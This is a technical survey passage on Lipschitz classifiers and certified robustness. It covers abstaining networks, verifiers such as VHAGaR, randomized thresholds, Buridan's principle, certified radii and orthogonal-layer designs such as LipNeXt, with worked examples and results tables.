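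In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use the signed distance to argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can learn complicated boundaries, contrary to common belief. They trained one network to reproduce the signed distance to a stage of the Koch snowflake, a very jagged curve made by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to the sides of larger ones. They trained another on photographs with random labels, which requires an extremely convoluted boundary, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on its training images. They conclude that a Lipschitz condition on the score limits the score's slope but not the shape of the boundary.

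*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) proves a stronger result about a simple test for whether the label is constant within δ of an input. An input passes if its score margin is at least δK, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the differences between class scores. Every input that passes has a constant label within δ, but the test may wrongly reject other inputs whose label is also constant within δ. Leino calls the test complete on a family of functions if, for every function in the family, some function in the family gives the same labels and the test wrongly rejects no inputs for it. Leino proves that the test is complete on the family of all Lipschitz functions.

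The proof adapts the signed distance to any number of classes. It assigns the score d_B(x) to the predicted class and 0 to every other class. The labels stay the same, and the score margin equals the distance to the boundary. The difference between any two class scores has Lipschitz constant 1, by essentially the same two-case argument as before. An input therefore passes the test exactly when its distance to the boundary is at least δ.

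The theorem fails for networks of ReLU units because their scores are made of flat pieces. Suppose an input consists of two numbers and is harmful if either is positive. The score max(x₁, x₂) gives the right labels and has Lipschitz constant 1. At the point (0.4, 0.4) the score is 0.4, but the nearest boundary point is the corner at (0, 0), which is 0.57 away. The test with δ = 0.5 rejects this point even though its label is constant within 0.5. To avoid such mistakes, the score's contours would have to follow a circular arc around the corner, which flat pieces can only approximate.

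These results show that a suitable score exists, but finding the signed distance for a given network takes a lot of computation because it requires searching for the nearest input with a different label. In *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues try to build networks that output the signed distance directly. They start from the fact that, wherever its gradient exists, the signed distance changes at a rate of exactly 1 per unit of distance in its steepest direction.

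They prove a partial converse, that a differentiable function with this property around its boundary equals the signed distance near the boundary. But the only differentiable functions that have the property everywhere are linear ones, whose boundaries are flat. The signed distance to a circle, for example, is not differentiable at the centre, where every boundary point is equally near. They therefore require the property only almost everywhere, and their networks approximate the signed distance.

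*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for uncountably many classification functions, training can produce an unstable network even though a stable and accurate one exists.

### Rescaling the scores

If we put the signed distance through a sigmoid, an input 0.1 from the boundary gets a probability of only σ(0.1) ≈ 0.525. Multiplying the signed distance by 22 raises this to 0.9 without moving the boundary, but it also raises the Lipschitz constant of the probability from ¼ to 5.5. A developer can therefore choose the location of the boundary and the steepness of the probability separately, although the steepness still determines the width of the transition band.

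The same applies to any classifier with two labels. The table shows what happens when we multiply all its scores by 10. Here z is the original difference between the scores, and the slopes are per unit of z.

| Original score difference z | Probability before | Probability after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.249 | 1.966 |
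| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.993 | 0.235 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.99995 | 0.197 | 0.0005 |

The probability becomes ten times steeper at the boundary, but about 400 times flatter at z = 1.

Von Berg and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant of a classifier's scores need not reflect the geometry of the decision boundary. If the classifier picks the label with the highest score, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes their Lipschitz constant but not the labels. Béthune and colleagues note that dividing any network's scores by their Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same labels.

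Boundary thickness has this problem too. For a linear classifier, dividing the scores by 10 makes the boundary ten times as thick without making any input harder to misclassify. Thickness alone therefore can't explain why some of Yang and colleagues' networks performed better on corrupted images. Presumably the training methods that thickened the boundary also moved it.

Rescaling the scores changes some labels if the operator uses a threshold other than 0.5. At τ = 0.8, the boundary lies where z = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. After we multiply the scores by 10, it lies where the original z ≈ 0.139, so every input between these two values changes from "harmless" to "harmful". To keep the old labels, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 0.999999.

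### Classes with a gap between them

The proof that labels can't be Lipschitz uses inputs on a line from one class to the other. If no inputs occur between the classes, a label can be Lipschitz on the inputs that do occur. Suppose every harmful input is at least a distance g from every harmless one. Two labels, written as 0 and 1, differ by at most 1, and they differ only if the inputs are at least g apart. So

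|label(x) − label(x′)| ≤ (1/g) · d(x, x′).

With a gap of 0.1, the label has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* likewise restricts its training and test sets to well-separated inputs, so that a tiny change can't make the correct label jump. Von Berg and colleagues use a gap to apply results about Lipschitz functions to classifiers. They set aside the inputs near the boundary and keep those at least some distance r from it. On the inputs that remain, the label has a constant of at most 1/r. (Their own figure is 2/r because they write the labels as −1 and 1.)

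The next step uses a 1934 theorem that a Lipschitz function defined on part of a space can be extended to the whole space with the same constant. Suppose one class consists of all numbers up to 0 and the other of all numbers from 0.1 upwards. The extension can rise from 0 to 1 in a straight line with slope 10, passing 0.5 at x = 0.05. Because the extended function takes values between 0 and 1, it works like a probability rather than a label, and its transition band lies entirely inside the gap.

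A gap between the classes is thus enough for a Lipschitz score to classify the data perfectly, and Béthune and colleagues prove that some 1-Lipschitz network then does so. Researchers have measured such gaps in standard image datasets. But a user can submit an input from inside the gap, for example by averaging the pixels of two photographs. If the classifier returns a label for every possible image, the label jumps somewhere in the gap.

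### Texts and other discrete inputs

Two different texts can't be arbitrarily close, because they are at least one edit apart. A probability never changes by more than 1, so for any two different texts

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ 1 ≤ d(x, x′),

where d counts edits. Every probability on texts is therefore 1-Lipschitz per edit, and so is every 0/1 label. This includes an absurd classifier that labels a text "harmful" if it has an odd number of characters.

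A Lipschitz constant is informative only if it is well below 1. With L = 0.1 per edit, moving the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 takes at least 8 edits, and with L = 0.01 it takes at least 80.

Scores are different because they have no upper limit. To move the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the difference between the two scores must change by 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.4. If that difference can change by at most 1 per edit, the move takes at least 5 edits, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 is restrictive when it applies to the scores. A constant per edit is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether it applies to the scores or to the probability.

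Digital images are discrete too. If each pixel has 256 evenly spaced brightness levels from 0 to 1, two different images differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel. Any 0/1 label on such images therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 255 under either the Euclidean or the largest-coordinate metric. But a constant of 255 allows the label to flip when one pixel changes by one level, a change nobody would notice.

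The argument from a chain of small steps also applies when distance is the number of changed features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* notes that the global constant-label condition then holds trivially for any δ below 1 and fails for every non-trivial classifier once δ is 1 or more. The same is true of texts, since we can turn any text into any other by making one edit at a time. A classifier that calls some texts harmful and others harmless must therefore give different labels to two texts that are a single edit apart. Those two texts may be gibberish that no ordinary user would type, but an attacker could still type them.

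## How can a yes-or-no decision be made close to the boundary?

A classifier that must label every input can't keep its label constant within a fixed distance of every input. Researchers have found three ways to weaken this requirement while keeping it meaningful. The classifier can decline to answer near the boundary, the guarantee can exempt inputs with a small score margin, or the classifier can choose labels at random in close cases.

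### Declining to answer

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds an extra class, written ⊥, that means "no reliable answer". A classifier F is then globally robust at distance δ if

F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥, whenever d(x, x′) ≤ δ.

A classifier that returns ⊥ for everything meets this definition, so we also need to know how often it answers.

Any network with known Lipschitz bounds on its scores can meet the definition. Let y_i be the score of class i at an input x, let K_i be an upper bound on that score's Lipschitz constant, and let j be the class with the highest score. The network computes one more score,

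y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j) · r over all classes i other than j,

where r is the distance within which the label must stay the same. It returns j if y_j is greater than y_⊥, and ⊥ otherwise.

Suppose the scores are 3 for "harmful" and 1 for "harmless", each with a bound of 2. For r = 0.3, y_⊥ is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, which is below 3, so the network outputs "harmful". For r = 0.6, y_⊥ is 3.4, which is above 3, so the network abstains.

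The proof has two steps. First, if an input moves by at most r, the highest score falls by at most K_j · r and any other score rises by at most K_i · r. A lead of more than (K_i + K_j) · r therefore can't disappear, so the original network's label is constant within r of every input that gets an answer. Second, suppose two inputs both get answers and are at most 2r apart. Their midpoint is within r of each, so the original network gives the midpoint the same label as both of them, and the two answers must agree. Different answers are thus always more than 2r apart. (For texts, a string halfway through the shortest sequence of edits can serve as the midpoint.)

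An arbitrarily small change can still switch the output from "harmful" to ⊥, an abstention. The definition allows this because it only forbids two different answers close together. This also avoids the argument from a chain of small steps, because "harmful" and "harmless" can each border ⊥ without bordering each other. A series of small steps from one to the other has to cross a band of abstentions.

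If an operator blocks every request on which the classifier abstains (⊥), there are again only two outcomes, and a tiny change can turn "allow" into "block". But a request that the classifier labels "harmful" can't get through after a change of 2r or less, because every request within that distance is labeled "harmful" or ⊥. Blocking abstentions therefore protects against missed harm but may block harmless requests near the boundary, while allowing them lets those harmless requests through but may also let through harmful ones.

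*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* tested the method on images, using Euclidean distance. It doesn't report what share of images the network abstained on, but we can bound that share using the underlying network's accuracy and the certified robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the network both answers and classifies correctly.

| Test images | Radius r | Underlying accuracy | Answered correctly | Correct label withheld | Total abstentions |
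|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3% | 3.3–4.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2% | 34.2–37.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% | 18.6–41.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 13.1% | 13.1–77.6% |

The ranges are wide for the harder datasets because we don't know how many wrong labels the network also withheld. Even the lower ends are substantial. On CIFAR-10 the network withheld about a quarter of its correct labels to protect against quite small changes.

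These networks were trained with the extra score as an ordinary output. Because ⊥ is never the correct label, this training penalizes a network whose scores change too steeply for it to answer. On networks with standard training, the same test certified 0.0% of the images in every dataset.

The guarantee also depends on each K_i being a true upper bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier implementations were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. One cause is power iteration, a common method for estimating how much a layer can stretch its input. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can make the bound too small. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code.

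Abstention doesn't require a Lipschitz score. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) point out that any classifier becomes globally robust if it answers only where a separate analysis has proved its label stable. They developed such an analysis for decision trees, whose outputs jump from one value to another. An analysis that misses some stable inputs is still safe, but it causes unnecessary abstentions.

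Abstention is provably necessary in at least one setting. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) considers a network so steep that a tiny change to an image can move the image's features, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, by any distance. The attacker chooses the distance, but the direction is random. If the classifier must always answer, then for at least one class the attacker succeeds on almost every example with a probability of nearly ½. This is because at least one class fills no more than half of a very large ball, so a random direction leads out of that class about half the time.

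Balcan and colleagues then let the classifier answer "don't know". It copies the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise abstains. With many features and well-separated classes, moving an input in a random direction is very unlikely to bring it within τ of an example from the wrong class. A smaller τ makes errors rarer and abstentions more common. The result counts only wrong answers as failures, so it does not protect against an attacker who only needs the classifier to abstain.

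### Exempting inputs with a small margin

A classifier can also label every input, with a guarantee for only some of the labels. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* requires that no permitted change alter the label of any input with a score margin of at least m (δ in the paper), and searches for the smallest m that meets this requirement. Inputs with smaller margins still get a label, but without the guarantee.

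If the differences between class scores have Lipschitz constant K and the permitted input changes have size at most δ, Leino's test implies that any m greater than Kδ is enough. The smallest sufficient m may be much lower, because Kδ assumes that the differences change at the maximum rate K over the full distance δ.

The paper's verifier, VHAGaR, searches the inputs whose label a permitted change can alter for the one with the largest margin. It encodes the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If it runs out of time, it returns a lower and an upper bound on the smallest m.

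The experiments used six networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons that classified digits, clothing or small photographs. VHAGaR could run for up to three hours on each pair of original and target classes. The table gives average results for a digit classifier with 550 neurons, as a percentage of the largest margin that any input could produce.

| Permitted change | Smallest m |
|---|---|
| Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% |
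| Brightening by up to 0.1 | 15–22% |
| Changing each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% |
| Black 9 × 9 square in the centre | 36% |
| Changing each pixel by up to 0.1 | 49–59% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 80–81% |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | 93% |

The largest margin among the images in the dataset was only 30% on the same scale, so on these averages the last four guarantees cover none of them. A smaller digit classifier, trained against adversarial examples, did better. It needed a margin of 57–58% when each pixel could change by 0.05, and its dataset images had margins of up to 73%.

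The required margins are so high partly because the condition applies to every possible image, including meaningless noise. For pixel changes up to 0.1, a search starting from 70,000 images found label changes only at margins up to 18%, while VHAGaR found them at 49%. An attacker could submit the images responsible for this difference, even if ordinary users never do.

VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds on m were 1.9 apart on average, in the units of the scores. For the older verifier Marabou, the gap was 154.7. Marabou's upper bounds also often exceeded the largest possible margin, and a bound that high exempts every input.

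In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) used the probability of the winning class in place of the margin. If this probability exceeds a threshold κ, every input within the permitted distance must have the same label. They extended Marabou to handle an approximation of the softmax, and used binary search to find the smallest κ they could verify.

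That κ depends on the scale of the scores, as an operator's threshold τ does. With two classes, multiplying all the scores by 10 raises a κ of 0.9 to about 0.9999999997 without changing any label. VHAGaR's percentages avoid this problem because rescaling multiplies the margin and the largest possible margin by the same factor.

### Drawing the threshold at random

Choosing the threshold at random gives every input a yes or no while letting the probability of "yes" change gradually. Suppose the answer is "yes" when a score s(x) is at least t, and the score has Lipschitz constant C. If we draw t from a probability density q that never exceeds M/C, the probability of "yes" has a Lipschitz constant of at most M.

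Two inputs x and x′ get different answers only if t falls between their scores. The difference between their probabilities of "yes" is therefore the area under q between s(x) and s(x′). This area is at most the height of q times its width, so

|P(yes | x) − P(yes | x′)| ≤ (M/C) · |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ (M/C) · C · d(x, x′) = M · d(x, x′).

The probability of "yes" is thus M-Lipschitz. With M = 2 and C = 1, the threshold's density can't exceed 2. Since the area under the density must be 1, the threshold has to be spread over a range of at least 0.5. For example, we could draw it uniformly at random between 0.25 and 0.75. A score of 0.3 then gets "yes" with probability 0.1, and a score of 0.35 with probability 0.2.

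Inputs with scores in this range make up the transition band. Randomizing the threshold means their answers are drawn at random, as people's are under Dwork and colleagues' fairness condition, but it doesn't narrow the band.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) applies this method to decisions such as loans, where applicants may change their features to get a "yes". An applicant will do this only if the threshold t is close enough to make raising their score worthwhile. Let a be the largest worthwhile increase. Applicants with scores between t − a and t raise them to t and get "yes", while those below t − a keep their scores and get "no".

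A fixed threshold now makes both the outcome and the cost jump at t − a. An applicant just above this point gets a "yes" at a cost almost equal to its value, while an applicant just below gets a "no" at no cost. Zuo and Khalili prove that neither the outcome nor the cost is a Lipschitz function of the original features. Their proof assumes that the score changes at no less than a fixed positive rate between any two applicants. This is impossible for a continuous score with two or more freely varying features, because some applicants with different features will always have the same score. The assumption is also stronger than necessary, since both jumps exist for any continuous score that passes through t − a.

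Capping the density of the threshold fixes the problem with the outcome, because applicants' adjustments shift the threshold by only *a*. A cap also makes the expected cost Lipschitz, though it may have to be stricter. To find the best density, Zuo and Khalili divide the range of thresholds into bins, estimate the error rate in each, and minimize the expected error by linear programming. The solution puts as much probability as the cap allows on the thresholds with the lowest estimated error rates.

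They tested this on 5,000 simulated applicants drawn from FICO credit score distributions, and on records of 18,692 law students, predicting which students would pass the bar exam. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found, averaged here over both classes. The last column shows the largest change in the probability of "yes" per unit of distance between any two people in the data.

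| Data | Cap on the density (M/C) | F1 | Largest change per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | None (fixed threshold) | 0.986 | 4.421 |
| Credit scores | 1 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Credit scores | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.100 |
| Law students | None (fixed threshold) | 0.680 | 3.164 |
| Law students | 1 | 0.587 | 0.561 |
| Law students | 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.175 |

The credit classifier lost almost no accuracy, while the law school classifier lost a lot even at the loosest cap. The caps aren't comparable between the two datasets because the scores have different units. The figures for fixed thresholds look better than they should because they are finite only when the data contain finitely many people. In general, two people on opposite sides of a fixed threshold can be arbitrarily close.

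### Can identical cases get different verdicts?

A random threshold has the drawback that two identical applicants may get different answers. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, add that a randomized classifier is vulnerable to repeated attempts. If a guard model blocks a harmful request with probability 0.9 and draws a new threshold each time, someone who submits the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once.

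One method is to draw a random threshold once and use it for every case. Identical cases then always get the same answer. Similar cases usually do too, because the chance that they get different answers equals the difference between their probabilities of "yes". With a Lipschitz constant of M = 2, two applicants 0.01 apart have at most a 2% chance of getting different answers. If each had a separate draw and a probability of "yes" near 0.5, that chance would be about 50%.

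Giving each input its own fixed threshold doesn't ensure that similar inputs get the same answer. Wu and colleagues examine an earlier method that assigns these thresholds with a hash function, which converts each input into a number that looks random. Identical inputs get the same answer, but in the worst case two very similar inputs still get different answers almost half the time.

The drawback of a single shared threshold is that the overall result depends heavily on one draw. If every applicant has a 0.5 probability of "yes", either all of them get "yes" or none do. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which nearby inputs usually share a threshold and distant ones usually don't. This keeps the overall rate of "yes" steadier, but adds up to ½ to the Lipschitz constant (with distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1), plus a small fixed allowance.

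Using one stored random threshold for every case treats identical cases alike, but it still leaves a sharp boundary. Once the threshold is drawn, people just above and just below it are certain to get different answers, because the Lipschitz condition only limits how much their chances differ before the draw. An attacker who can submit many variants of a request can also find a stored threshold by binary search. Drawing a new threshold for each request prevents this, but it lets the attacker resubmit the same request until it succeeds.

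Computers can't meet the condition exactly either, because they can only draw thresholds from a finite list. Wu and colleagues prove that with N possible classifiers, the chance of disagreement must jump by at least 1/N somewhere in a convex input space. With 1,000 thresholds, the minimum jump is 0.001, which is unlikely to matter in practice.

### Buridan's principle

Physical devices also have difficulty deciding near a boundary. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can always make a discrete choice from a continuous range of inputs within a fixed time. The principle is named after the story of an ass that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

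An ass starts at some position x between two bales of hay, one at 0 and the other at 1. If physics is continuous, the ass's position after t seconds is a continuous function of x. An ass that starts at either bale stays there, so some starting positions must leave the ass between the bales after t seconds. This is true for every t, including times long enough for the ass to starve.

Lamport argues that the usual suggestion, a special rule for the ass to follow when it can't decide, still requires a discrete choice, because the ass must decide whether it is undecided. In his example, a driver at a railway crossing resolves to stop whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross, but the driver can hesitate over whether it is unclear.

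Abstention leaves the same problem, since adding ⊥ as an output replaces one boundary with two. Globally robust networks avoid the impossibility proof for labels because their definition of robustness allows the output to change between a label and ⊥. Buridan's principle still applies, because it concerns the time needed to choose any discrete output, including ⊥. Random noise doesn't help either. It can stop someone from deliberately placing the ass at a point of indecision, but Lamport notes that it is as likely to push the ass into such a point as out of it.

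The principle has little practical effect on classifiers in software. A digital computer normally works with values that are already discrete, and it can compare a score with a threshold in a fixed number of steps, however close the two are. The principle applies earlier, when a device such as a camera converts a continuous signal to digital form. In a well-designed circuit, the probability of still being undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short delay makes failure negligible.

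Buridan's principle also does not cover whether a decision is right or robust. In Lamport's main computing example, a processor must decide whether to handle a signal now or one instruction later, and either choice is fine if it is made in time. A guard model returns a label on time, but near the boundary, a slightly different request might have received the other label.

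## How does a known Lipschitz constant certify a prediction?

An input far enough from the decision boundary keeps its label when it changes slightly. If we know a classifier's Lipschitz constant, we can calculate a distance, called the certified radius, within which the label is guaranteed not to change. Apart from the constant, the calculation uses only the scores at that input, so a classifier can output a certified radius with each label with almost no extra computation.

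### From a score margin to a radius

Suppose a classifier's list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance. If an input moves by r, its list of scores moves by at most Lr. To change the label, this movement has to close the gap between the highest score and some other score. The cheapest way to close a gap of M is to lower the highest score by M/2 and raise the other by M/2, which moves the list of scores by

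√((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2.

The label therefore can't change while Lr is less than M/√2. The smallest gap to close is the score margin, so if M is the score margin, the certified radius is

r = M / (√2 · L).

For example, suppose the scores are 2.1 for "harmful" and 0.9 for "harmless", and L = 1. The margin is 1.2 and the certified radius is 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85. With L = 4, the same scores give a radius of only 0.21.

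The factor √2 is specific to Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues give the formula for other metrics. With the largest-coordinate metric, the factor is 2 because every score can change by the full Lr at once. The factor is also 2 if we know only that each score separately has Lipschitz constant L.

Multiplying the scores by 10 turns them into 21 and 9. The probability of "harmful" rises from σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77 to σ(12) ≈ 0.999994, but L also rises to 10, so the radius is still 12/(√2 · 10) ≈ 0.85. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *LiST* about temperature scaling, a common way to match a classifier's probabilities to how often it is right. It divides all the scores of a trained network by one number, which changes the probabilities but not the certified radii. A high probability is therefore not evidence that the label is stable. With L = 100, a classifier could give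 the same 0.77 as in the first example and have a certified radius of 0.0085.

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) extend the method to networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Each pixel has its own certified radius, but an attacker's change to the image is shared among all the pixels. Since squared distances add up, a change of size ε can flip a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii sum to at most ε². If every pixel has a radius of 0.1, a change of size 0.5 can flip at most 0.25/0.01 = 25 pixels. Certifying an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels took less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than with certificates based on random noise.

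### Using a local constant

A global Lipschitz constant has to bound the classifier's slope at its steepest point, which may be far from the input we care about. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that this suits a good classifier poorly, because its scores should be nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between them. The sharp changes determine the global constant, even for inputs deep inside a flat region.

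Their certificate uses a local constant instead. With two classes, let K_R be the Lipschitz constant of the score difference within distance R of the input. The label can't change within

min(M/K_R, R),

and we may choose whichever R makes this largest. The cap at R is necessary because K_R tells us nothing about slopes further away. With more classes, we do the same for each rival class and take the smallest result.

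Suppose the score difference is 1.2 at some input, and its slope is at most 0.5 within a distance of 1 but can reach 50 farther away. The global constant of 50 certifies a radius of 1.2/50 = 0.024. The local constant of 0.5, with R = 1, certifies a radius of min(1.2/0.5, 1) = 1, about 40 times as large.

For linear classifiers, this certificate equals the exact distance to the boundary. For networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko's local constants were up to 8 times smaller than constants derived from global bounds. But the computation grows rapidly with the number of layers, and the certified radii can still be very loose. On handwritten digits, one of their classifiers (a kernel method, not a neural network) had an average certified radius of 0.045, while the smallest changes they could find that altered the label averaged 3.12. The true average distance to the boundary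 is between these numbers, which differ by a factor of about 70.

### Why the constant has to be built in

Almost any network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training doesn't compute it. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound, so a certificate based on it is valid, but the certified radius may be too small to be useful. For example, suppose one layer multiplies two numbers by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has constant 10, so the product is 100. But together the layers return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using 100 instead of 1 would shrink the radius in the first example from 0.85 to 0.0085.

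The alternative is to search the neighbourhood of each input exhaustively for a change of label, which Katz and colleagues proved is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Brau and colleagues conclude that exact verification is too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size.

Researchers therefore design networks in which each layer has a known constant and the product of these constants is close to the network's true constant. Brau and colleagues report that a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on one CIFAR-10 photograph, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. On the same photograph, an ordinary ResNet-56 lost its whole margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07.

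### Keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz

The usual design gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network also has a constant of at most 1. Fixing L at 1 doesn't rule out any decision boundary, because rescaling the scores keeps the labels the same.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The simplest way to make the layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide W by its spectral norm, which sets the largest stretch to 1 but can leave other directions with much smaller factors. If the rescaled W keeps lengths in one direction and halves them in another, ten such layers can shrink differences in the second direction to 0.5¹⁰, about a thousandth of their size. Inputs that differ only in that direction then get almost the same scores, with tiny margins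 between them.

Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. These matrices rotate or reflect vectors and preserve every distance:

‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it maps all negative numbers to zero and so erases the differences between them. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort pairs of numbers or take absolute values between their linear layers, which preserves more of the distance between inputs.

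Ordinary training doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal, because each step adds a correction that can point in any direction. There are three common remedies.

Developers can add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of WᵀW − I. Reducing this penalty pushes every stretching factor of W towards 1. With a suitable step size, a factor w becomes w(1 + ½(1 − w²)) at each step, so a factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. But the rest of the loss also changes W, and compute limits developers to a few corrective steps per update. W therefore ends up only close to orthogonal, so a certificate that assumes L = 1 exactly could be false.

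**Parameterization.** Here the network doesn't store W. It stores an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts θ into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, with A = θ − θᵀ.

The matrix A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), so Wᵀ = exp(−A). Then WᵀW = exp(−A)exp(A) = I, so W is orthogonal whatever θ is. Suppose θ has rows (0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, −1). Then A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and exp(A) is a rotation by 0.5 radians, with rows (0.878, −0.479) and (0.479, 0.878). Training can change the four numbers in θ freely, and W is always a rotation. The drawback is that the computer has to evaluate the formula for every layer at every training step and differentiate the loss through it. After training, it can usually compute W once and store it.

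The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices. Optimization on the manifold starts with W on this surface and uses an update rule that keeps it there. If G is the ordinary gradient, the rule takes the skew-symmetric part S of WᵀG and replaces W with W · exp(−αS), where α is the step size. Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too, and W stays on the surface. The formula uses the same exponential as before, but applies it to the change in W rather than to W itself.

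This greatly reduces the computation needed for the exponential, because the changes are small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps only the terms up to A²/2 when the size of the update A is below 0.05, so the first dropped term is at most about 0.00002. These errors accumulate over many steps, so after each pass through the training data *LipNeXt* replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

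Convolutions, which most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels, are harder to handle. Brau and colleagues know of no manifold method that works on them directly. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in various directions, and rotates them back. Removing the shifts cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

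All these constructions are easy to implement incorrectly. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) built *Orthogonium*, a shared library of 1-Lipschitz layers, and their tests uncovered critical errors in existing implementations. An error that lets a layer's constant exceed 1 can invalidate every certificate computed for the network.

### Training for wide margins

With L fixed at 1, only the margin determines the certified radius. If a 1-Lipschitz network is trained without regard to margins, its certified radii may be correct but close to zero, so developers change the training loss to encourage larger margins.

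The standard loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The modified loss subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t before computing p. A typical offset is m = √2 · L · ε, the margin needed for a certified radius of ε.

If the scores are again 2.1 and 0.9 and "harmful" is correct, then with t = 1 and no offset, p is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. Training for a radius of 0.5 requires an offset of 0.71, which lowers p to 0.62 and raises the loss to 0.48. Training for a radius of 1 requires an offset of 1.41, which puts the "harmful" score below the other one, so p falls to 0.45 and the loss rises to 0.81. The network still classifies the example correctly, but the loss is about as high as for a narrow misclassification because the margin is too small for this radius.

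The temperature determines how soon training stops widening a margin. With ε = 0.5 and t = 0.1, p is 0.993 instead of 0.62, so widening the margin further would barely reduce the loss on this example. At higher temperatures, training continues to widen margins on examples the network already classifies correctly. Brau and colleagues report that this raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

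A temperature in the training loss can affect the certified radii because it changes which weights the network learns, whereas rescaling the scores of a trained network changes no certified radius. Chiron and colleagues vary L instead, which has the same effect as varying the temperature. In their experiments, the networks' probabilities were too low when L was small and too high when L was large. They matched the actual accuracy best at L ≈ 32. Their method, LiST, finds this value automatically during training. After each pass through the data, it computes the temperature T that would best correct the probabilities and replaces L with L/T. Runs from four different starting values all converged to the same L.

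### How much can current networks certify?

Hu and colleagues published LipNeXt in January 2026 and tested it at the radii that earlier papers had used. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages except the number of parameters. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at each radius.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
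| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

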